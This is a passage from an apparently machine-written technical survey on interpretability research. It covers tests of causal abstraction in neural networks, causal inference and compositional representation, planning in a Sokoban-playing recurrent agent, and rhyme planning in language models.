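Even linear maps can produce false successes. In the adding network whose output copies the second unit, suppose the new coordinates are u, the first unit, and v, the second unit minus the first. In the base run, u = 3 and v = 3. Replacing u with the source run's 9, keeping v, and converting back makes the first unit 9 and the second 9 + 3 = 12, so the output is 12. This works for every pair of inputs, so P passes with a score of 100%, although the output still does not depend on the first unit. The swap takes a + b from the idle first unit and uses it to change the second, which determines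 the output.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found such cases in trained models. A parasite feature joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Their clearest example is deliberately absurd, because an English verb's form can depend on whether its subject is singular or plural but never on the subject's gender. Yet they found a map under which changing "man" to "woman" inside Pythia 1B made the model favour "are" over "is".

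The map rotated the whole activation and then applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Pure rotations did much worse here, and no rotation makes P pass on every swap in the adding network. However, the paper proves that rotations can also find parasite features under stricter conditions.

The second example is harder to dismiss, because the variable is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for the carry, moving "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map achieved this in many cases, but the same signal could also change the answer by amounts other than ten. When the researchers removed the two directions, the model still solved 98.8% of two-digit sums, down from 99.1%. Removing random directions had about the same effect.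 Models can sometimes compensate for lost parts, so this doesn't prove that the directions are unused, but it is good evidence that the model doesn't need them.

To help tell these cases apart, the researchers also moved activations to points all over the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output. For a genuine variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the activations for singular subjects already lie in the region that produces "is", and those for plural subjects in the region that produces "are". In the parasitic cases, both groups lie where the output is the same, and the direction that separates them is at right angles to the one that changes the output.

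### Where does the hypothesis hold?

A score of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right for all inputs, or exactly right for some and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They test which pairs of inputs can exchange activations in both directions with the predicted effect, look for large groups in which almost every pair can, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

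They tried this on a small GPT-2 model trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are conditions that are each true half the time. One place in the middle of the model scored 78% for the hypothesis that it stored the final answer. The partition showed that the hypothesis worked mostly when "A and B" was false, where the answer is C, so the place was storing C. If the three conditions are independent, a place that holds only C should score about 81% for the final answer, close to the measured 78%. Repeating the procedure recovered "A and B" and then A as separate variables. So the model computes "(A and B) or C" and not "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer.

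The method also reproduced Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that, in lists of people and things, models reliably retrieve items by position only near the beginning and end. In lists of ten groups, the hypothesis held for the first three groups and the last one.

A third test shows why partitions need care. The researchers looked in Llama-3.1-8B's activations for a variable encoding the language spoken in a city. The score was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping "English" for "English" should change nothing, though, so activations that play no part in the answer would also score well. The partition helps show that the proposed variable fails, but the high scores within each group are weak evidence that it works anywhere.

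### How many swaps are enough?

Researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report one number. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats this number as an estimate of an average over all the inputs and swaps that a claim covers. The researcher has to state which inputs and swaps those are. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a different test from swapping each with probability 0.5, and a hypothesis may do well on one and badly on the other.

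For a sample size fixed in advance, a standard bound requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) swaps, where ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of missing the true value. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of one point requires 18,445. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses wider intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the score, and a refinement that needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in his experiments.

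Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. They then need to weight the results to keep the average unbiased. If a kind of swap makes up 1% of the swaps the claim covers but 50.5% of the sample, each result of that kind gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02.

This approach showed that some apparent differences between methods compared on GPT-2 were not statistically supported. But it accounts only for sampling error. The swap that used the idle unit in the adding network succeeds every time, so the approach would certify a very high score for it.

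### Networks whose program is known

These tests need to be checked, ideally on networks whose mechanism is already known. Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, produces such networks by turning programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021, describes computations in steps that a transformer's attention and feedforward layers can carry out. Smolensky and colleagues' compiled puzzle-solver is built in a similar way.

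Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used RASP to build six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10 (or 10 to 1). Two look for duplicates, which is enough because a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must contain all of them. For each program, they generated 100 networks with different weights and architectures.

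They used these networks to check a method for telling whether two networks run the same program, without knowing what the program is. The method compares how easily a linear map turns one network's activations into another's. If two programs are the same, a network should be no closer by this measure to variants of itself than to networks built from the other program. The score is 1 if the two groups are indistinguishable and 0 if they are always distinguishable. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding.

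The researchers then applied the method to trained models, using sentences like the one about the mango. Scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

Researchers could also use the same compiled networks to test distributed alignment search. If it found a "sorted list" variable in a network that only looks for duplicates, they would know the finding was false. They can also train a network to have a known mechanism, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does by teaching a network to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would. Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, though, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model.

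### What may one say after a passed test?

For the sum, one could defend the claim that "in at least 97% of cases, for these inputs and swaps, changing these directions alters the network's answer as changing a + b would." This is a much stronger claim than a probe can support. But it doesn't show that only one algorithm fits the network, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several can.

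To say that the network computes with the symbolic variable P, one would also need evidence that:

- removing the directions damages the network's ordinary performance;
- swapping a or b alone inside the directions fails, so that they hold the total and not its parts;
- the swaps work for values that played no part in finding the map.

The third result bears most directly on symbol-like processing.

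The best evidence about language models meets this standard fairly well. Feng and Steinhardt calculated their binding identifiers by averaging activations, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole activations between texts. Neither group trained a map to produce the predicted answers, so the objection about flexible maps does not apply. Their interventions could still put a network into states it never reaches by itself, a risk that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

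A failed test is harder to interpret. Rotations did not find a carry variable in Llama, and the more flexible map found what looks like a parasite. But the model may represent the carry in a non-linear form that neither method could detect.

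## Does causal inference require compositional representation?

Researchers who swap an activation in a network are running an experiment, since they set one value and observe the effect. Causal inference is about the effects of such changes in the world, and prediction alone cannot establish them. As Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, the number of storks predicts birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but adding storks would not produce more babies.

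### Seeing, setting and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a medical example of each: what does a symptom tell us about a disease, will aspirin cure my headache, and was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

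Suppose it rains in a city on half of all days. On a rainy day, there is a 90% chance that people have their umbrellas open and an 80% chance of a traffic jam. On a dry day, the chances are 10% and 20%. Rain is a common cause of open umbrellas and jams, which have no effect on each other. How likely is a jam when the umbrellas are closed?

| Level | Situation | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Association | We see that the umbrellas are closed | 26% |
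| Intervention | The city bans umbrellas | 50% |
| Counterfactual | Yesterday the umbrellas were open and there was a jam. What if they had been closed? | 100% |

If we see closed umbrellas, the chance of rain is 0.1, so the chance of a jam is 0.1×0.8 + 0.9×0.2 = 0.26. A ban on umbrellas gives no evidence about the weather, so the chance of rain is still 0.5 and the chance of a jam is 0.5×0.8 + 0.5×0.2 = 0.5. Yesterday's jam would have happened even with the umbrellas closed, because they didn't cause it.

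In a second imaginary city, opening umbrellas causes rain. People open them on half of all days, rain follows 90% of the time if they are open and 10% if they are closed, and jams depend on rain as before. Every combination of umbrellas, rain and jams is exactly as common as in the first city, but here a ban on umbrellas would cut the chance of a jam to 26%. Nobody could tell the two cities apart from records of these events, however long, unless the records included which event came first. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) restates the general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that information from one level is almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level.

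Experiments can't answer every causal question either. Suppose half of all headaches go within an hour, with or without aspirin. Aspirin may do nothing, or it may cure the headaches that would have lasted and prolong the ones that would have gone. A randomised trial would give the same result either way. But if your headache went after you took an aspirin, the two possibilities differ on what would have happened without it. If aspirin does nothing, the headache would have gone anyway, and if aspirin cures some headaches and prolongs others, it would have lasted.

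### Why separate mechanisms make the answer computable

A structural causal model gives each variable its own rule, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a random term for everything the model leaves out. To predict the effect of the umbrella ban, we replace the umbrella rule with "closed" and run the rules for rain and jams unchanged. To answer a counterfactual question, we infer the random terms from what actually happened, then keep them fixed while we replace the rule and rerun the model.

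This works only if replacing one rule leaves the others alone. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They add the hypothesis that small changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms. If the first city's climate changes so that it rains on 80% of days, a learner that stores the causal rules has to update one number. A learner that describes the same data in the order umbrellas, rain, jams has to update three:

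| Stored number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal order** | | |
| Chance of rain | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of open umbrellas, given rain or no rain | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| Chance of a jam, given rain or no rain | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| **Umbrellas first** | | |
| Chance of open umbrellas | 50% | 74% |
| Chance of rain, given open or closed umbrellas | 90%, 10% | 97%, 31% |
| Chance of a jam, given rain or no rain | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |

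Schölkopf and colleagues give a real example. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland are at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both countries, so the part of a model that describes this effect in one country can be reused for the other.

A structural causal model is compositional, because its rules and the way they connect determine its answers. Like the words of a language, a small number of rules can cover many cases. If an experimenter can leave each of 20 yes-or-no variables alone, set it to yes or set it to no, there are about 3.5 billion possible experiments, and a model with 20 rules, one for each variable, covers them all.

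*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar argument to human thought. People looking at a tower of blocks can judge whether it will fall, and what would happen if a block were missing, two were glued together, or all the blocks of one colour were much heavier. Lake and colleagues favour the idea that people run something like a video game's physics software, with separate objects that obey common laws. A network called PhysNet matched people at judging real towers, but it needed at least 100,000 training scenes to learn that single judgement. Lake and colleagues' own program represented a handwritten character as the pen strokes that produce it, and learned to recognise new characters from one example as well as people do. They took no position on whether causal and compositional knowledge has to be built in or can be learned.

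Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, divide knowledge into stable mechanisms and the changing variables they act on. They see attention as a way to choose which object a mechanism applies to, much as a program passes different arguments to one function. They doubt that more data and computing power will be enough without more built-in preferences of this kind. But they also call built-in structure "training data in disguise", since more data can make up for weaker structure, and they expect its advantage to shrink on very large datasets. Their argument therefore gives better support to the claim that structure helps than to the claim that it is necessary.

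### Are networks limited to correlations?

The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2012 that deep learning techniques "lack ways of representing causal relationships", and he stood by this in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). *Neurosymbolic Systems of Perception and Cognition* (Latapie, Kilic et al., 2022) describes current subsymbolic representations (roughly, those that deep learning produces) as "exclusively correlational", with no record of which variable causes which.

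Neural networks can represent causal models. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that causal models built out of neural networks can match any structural causal model at all three of Pearl's levels. These models have separate mechanisms, so the result does not show that modularity is unnecessary. The paper also notes that some generative networks can fit any set of observations and still fail to represent the effects of interventions.

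The claim is largely right about learning from observations alone, but it applies to every learner. A symbolic program that had only the first city's records could store the rule "umbrellas cause rain" and wrongly predict that banning umbrellas would prevent jams. So compositional representation is not sufficient for causal inference, because the program also needs experiments or correct assumptions about what causes what.

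Compositional representation is also not necessary for every causal question. If the city banned umbrellas on randomly chosen days, a network trained to predict jams from whether there was a ban could correctly learn that bans make no difference, without representing rain. Schölkopf and colleagues make a related point about reinforcement learning systems, many of which estimate the reward that will follow an action. This is a question about an intervention, and the systems can learn the answer from data because they act and see the results. But the network that learned about umbrella bans would have to be retrained after the climate changed, whereas the structural model would need only one new number to predict that jams now occur on 68% of days, with or without a ban.

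### A common cause inside small transformers

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, examined what networks learn from data that a common cause produced. Their training texts consisted of groups of three symbols, one for the value of a cause (plus or minus) and two for the values of its effects. Each group came from one of three contexts, which had different symbols. An effect matched its cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The symbols in each group came in random order, so a symbol's position did not reveal its role.

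The networks had to predict the next symbol. In one context, the researchers never trained them to predict the cause after both effects, so to succeed there the networks had to apply a method learned in the other two contexts. If each effect matches its cause with probability 0.8, one "plus" effect makes a "plus" cause 80% likely. Two "plus" effects make it 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, likely, and two effects that disagree make either cause 50% likely.

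The researchers trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The transformers' error in the withheld cases was about ten times their overall error, but still far below that of a random baseline. The vectors for the symbols had the same arrangement in every context. One direction separated the cause from its effects, another separated the two effects from each other, and a third separated the values plus and minus.

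After the attention step, one coordinate showed whether the evidence so far favoured plus, minus or neither, but not how many effects had pointed that way. The network's final normalisation step compensated by strengthening the prediction when two effects agreed, though not enough in the withheld cases.

Mohammadpour and Franke then changed this coordinate directly. The predictions for the cause and the remaining effect moved together, as the rules of probability require. For example, if the cause is 80% likely to be plus and effects match it 80% of the time, the remaining effect should be plus with probability 0.8×0.8 + 0.2×0.2 = 0.68.

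This is good evidence against the view that prediction training produces only unstructured correlations. It is not evidence of causal inference in Pearl's sense, because the networks only made predictions, and nobody tested whether they could predict what would happen if someone set one of the variables. The data could not have settled that question anyway, because a chain from one "effect" through the "cause" to the other would produce the same texts, just as the two cities produce the same records. The networks therefore found the variable that links the other two, but not the direction of causation. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge this limit, and they do not expect the results to transfer directly to large models.

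### How well do language models answer causal questions?

Language models also learn from text that reports experiments and states causes, so they have more to go on than someone with only the city's records. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) studied CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.7% of 9,866 new questions right, compared with 55.5% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on older sets of questions that used nonsense words or contradicted common sense.

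Clarke and colleagues doubt that such scores reflect causal reasoning:

- A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 86.8% using only surface features such as the wording and the order of the numbers.
- Removing the description of what causes what cost five frontier models at most 4.2 percentage points.
- When the researchers removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

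Everyday knowledge might explain part of the last two results, since the new questions were about ordinary subjects, where a model can often guess a missing cause. Still, the scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning.

On CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions, all the commercial models scored close to chance (50%). GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, about the same as the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B (50.8%). But after Clarke and colleagues trained Llama and three other open-weight models on CLadder questions, the four scored between 59.2% and 71.5%, and the random forest scored 79.1%. These results are hard to interpret, because something about the test's format may be lowering the commercial models' scores, and CounterBench seems to share some surface patterns with CLadder.

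Few tests directly measure whether models can compose causal steps. Clarke and colleagues cite one, by Maasch and colleagues (2025), in which only OpenAI's o1 did not get worse as the problems became more complex. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks open-ended questions about the long-run consequences of a changed premise, which a model has to trace through several interacting mechanisms. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1. *CCRV-Bench* (2026), which uses images, found that models recognised visible causal relations well but were less reliable at using them to predict unseen or altered outcomes.

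Such scores go out of date quickly. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in data analysis, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of the tests in one ranking and 90.4% in another, compared with 81.0% and 69.0% for GPT-5.5. None of these benchmarks tests a model's internal representations, so the scores don't show whether a model represents, or can represent, mechanisms separately.

### Necessary or only helpful?

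The case that causal inference requires compositional representation is strongest when a system has seen a few interventions and has to predict the effects of many new combinations. It then needs some way to use the fact that most mechanisms stay the same when one changes, because otherwise it has no basis for predicting the new cases from the old ones. But the mechanisms need not be explicit symbols. In the models of *The Causal-Neural Connection* they are neural networks, and Mohammadpour and Franke's transformers represent variables as separate directions in a shared vector.

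For a single causal question with enough experimental data, the evidence suggests only that compositional representation is helpful, not that it is required. Representing mechanisms separately lets a learner reuse what it knows and adapt from fewer examples, but ordinary prediction can also find the answer.

A direct comparison would train modular and ordinary networks on the same few interventions and test both on combinations neither has seen. *Compositional Models for Estimating Causal Effects* (2024) notes that most work on compositional models had studied prediction, leaving their role in reasoning about interventions unexplored, and presents its work as a first step.

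## What does planning inside a recurrent network look like?

A learner that can predict the effects of single actions can plan by finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The argument that planning needs compositional representation is that there are too many possible sequences to store a separate response for each. With four moves to choose from at each step, there are about a billion billion sequences of 30 moves. The learner therefore has to build plans from steps that it can reuse in any place and order. It also has to hold the plan in memory while acting on it, and replace a part that fails without losing the rest.

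The most detailed evidence that a network can do this comes from an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A game with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four target squares in a walled grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The training levels are 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, and half of them take 30 moves or more.

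Arthur Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. It is a convolutional LSTM, which has an ordinary LSTM's gates but stores its hidden state as a stack of maps called channels. Each channel holds one number for every square of the grid. To update a square, the network reads the three-by-three patch around it in every channel and multiplies the numbers by small sets of weights called kernels, which are the same for every square.

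The network has three layers with 32 channels each. It runs through them three times before every move, and each pass is called a tick. The hidden state carries over from one move to the next, and a feedforward network turns the last layer's state into a move.

The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning. It lost a little reward for each move and gained some for placing boxes and finishing levels. It had no built-in component to predict the effects of moves or search through possible moves. Guez and colleagues found that the agent solved more levels if it could compute for a few extra steps before its first move. This suggests planning, but a large collection of habits might also work better with more time to compute.

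### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes on the agent's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it.

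Each probe had only 160 weights and read only the 32 numbers stored for that square in one layer. Both did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had already computed most of the answer. The predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets when drawn on the board. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

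To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the required move at the start of the long route. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. This is stronger evidence than the Differentiable Neural Computer's block puzzle, where a classifier could predict the first move but nobody changed the stored plan.

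The test levels were simple, however. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and studied it on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing the plan to one specific new direction redirected the box 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. They used this measure because changing the plan often failed when the new push would leave a box stuck.

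They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves, and the plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to walk in circles because it needed time to compute and had no way to stand still.

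### A plan stored as a map

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of the plan is readable without probes. Many channels stand for a direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares:

| Square the box is on | Channel with a high value |
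|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | Down |
| Row 2, column 1 | Down |
| Row 3, column 1 | Right |
| Row 3, column 2 | Right |

To follow this plan, the network only has to look up the box's current square. The box's position determines the next step, so the network needs no separate counter to track its place in the plan.

The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold the planned movements of boxes, the agent or both. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next move, or have no clear meaning. To test this division, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the size of the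 groups doesn't fully explain the difference.

Writing a different direction into the box-movement channels changed the agent's move as intended 86.3% of the time. Doing the same to the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, probably because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

A single map has trouble when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, because it doesn't record which box each direction belongs to. A set of features such as "Mary-patient" has a similar problem with two verbs. The network partly solves this by keeping separate channels for moves up to about ten steps away and for later moves. A long-term channel holds the second box's direction, which passes to a short-term channel after the first box has moved.

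### How the weights build a plan

Because the channels have readable meanings, the researchers could work out what many of the kernels between them do:

1. The network raises the path channels on squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels copy this activity to the next square, forward from a box and backward from a target. Other, weaker kernels pass it to a channel for a different direction, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
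3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path. The same extension kernels carry the negative values back along the path and erase its last steps, so that another route can take over.
4. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on each square, until the strongest remains.

The researchers tested the third step on a 20 by 20 level in which the first route runs into a wall. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and drew a path through the wall. In a similar test on 512 levels, the change stopped the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The fourth step also produces negative values in short-term channels, which helps explain the lower figure.

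A test of the fourth step used a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route wins within a couple of moves, but both stayed active after the kernels that connect the two directions were removed.

These results bear on whether the agent searches, meaning that it compares several plans and picks the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it did not, because they could not find a stored value for each plan. The later work found a limited sort of comparison, based on the strength of each plan's activity, not its quality. In one experiment, the researchers gave the network two half-finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. It normally finds short routes only because they connect first.

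### Solving a 40 by 40 level

The kernels work on a grid of any size, but the feedforward network that picks the move accepts only 10 by 10 levels. The researchers replaced it with a small classifier that reads the next move from the last layer. Without retraining, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels of the original size or smaller. It also failed on simple zig-zag corridors of 16 by 16 squares or more, no matter how long it computed.

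Because of the weights, each extension passes on slightly less activity than it received, so a plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. In a simplified case where each square keeps 90% of the previous square's activity, 35% is left after 10 squares and about 1.5% after 40. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the activity no longer fades, and the LSTM's tanh functions stop it from growing without limit.

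Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 squares and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the misleading route. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows a plan at 1.4 getting stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 level. If activity never fades, the network can't easily abandon a wrong path. The fix is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism, since they used the way the plan failed to predict which weights to change.

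### What is compositional and what belongs to the grid

The steps are reusable. One kernel extends a path to the right on any square and for any box, and the network can chain such steps into routes longer than any in training. It can also erase part of a route and keep the rest, which it must be able to do if its plans are compositional.

Some of this reuse comes from the architecture. A convolutional network has to apply the same kernels to every square, just as He and Wu's machine has to use its tape-like memory. But the network learned the kernels in training, and the researchers found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different starting points.

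The network learned separate kernels for each direction, whereas a symbol-like rule for extending paths would work the same way in all of them. In the network studied most closely, "down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right", which can settle a tie.

The plan also depends on the map, because its steps can only join neighbouring squares. It has no symbol for a particular box, so the network can't store an instruction such as "move the second box first" in this format. The researchers can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its route for no good reason. These channels are therefore compositional in a narrower sense than a sentence or a program, since they combine moves into routes but haven't been shown to combine routes into larger plans.

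### Planning a rhyme

Language models have no map on which to lay out a plan, so researchers have looked for plans in tasks where an early word depends on a later one. Rhyming couplets are a good example, because the second line has to make sense and end in the right sound.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to split the model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other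 poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. In the simplest case, the model plans only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next.

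Of the five Qwen-3 models whose features they studied, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this consistently. Removing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in some of the smaller models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which models tend to choose anyway.

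### Does the rhyme shape the rest of the line?

When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models didn't seem to choose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it, since they were as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original second line as from the one they wrote with the changed features. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but hardly backward in couplets.

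In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found both kinds in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added the average difference in activations between two rhyme families to the model's activations at the end of the first line. They then removed the last word of the second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. The model produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the original rhyme for lines written without the change.

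A difference between the two tests may explain part of the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left the altered first line in place while the model chose the last word, and that line's push towards the new rhyme could have hidden a smaller contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could contribute.

Another difficulty is that both groups had to change something at the end of the first line. If the change is at the rhyming word, the model may treat the line as ending in a different sound. It could then look back at that word when it needs a rhyme, without having stored a plan.

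*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models rely on the rhyming word or the line break after it when choosing the next rhyme. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the larger models of all three families studied, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. But when Ma and Rui patched activations at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, kept relying on the rhyming word. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the information to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is rough, but the contrast with the other models is large.

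Maar and colleagues also found that changes at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. The evidence therefore shows that most of the open models use the rhyme early enough to affect some of the words before it, but not that they copy it into a separate plan.

### A route and a destination

The Sokoban agent stores the individual steps of a route, revises them when they hit an obstacle, and improves them with each tick. In language models, researchers have found something closer to a destination, such as a rhyme or a noun, but not a stored list of the words that lead there or anything like the pruning of a blocked path. A language model can write a longer plan into its own text, but that is a different kind of memory.

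The mechanisms in language models also seem less general. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma2 9B accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of changing the rhyme in four couplets, but contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets. A model that reuses steps within one task may not have a planner that works across tasks.

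These models are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size. They also suggest that ordinary training gives a model little incentive to plan. If it picks the wrong article during training, the text still continues with the right one, so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, a model's choices affect the situations it faces next, as they did for the Sokoban agent. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models further trained to follow instructions than in the versions without that training. This fits the suggestion, although such training changes much else.
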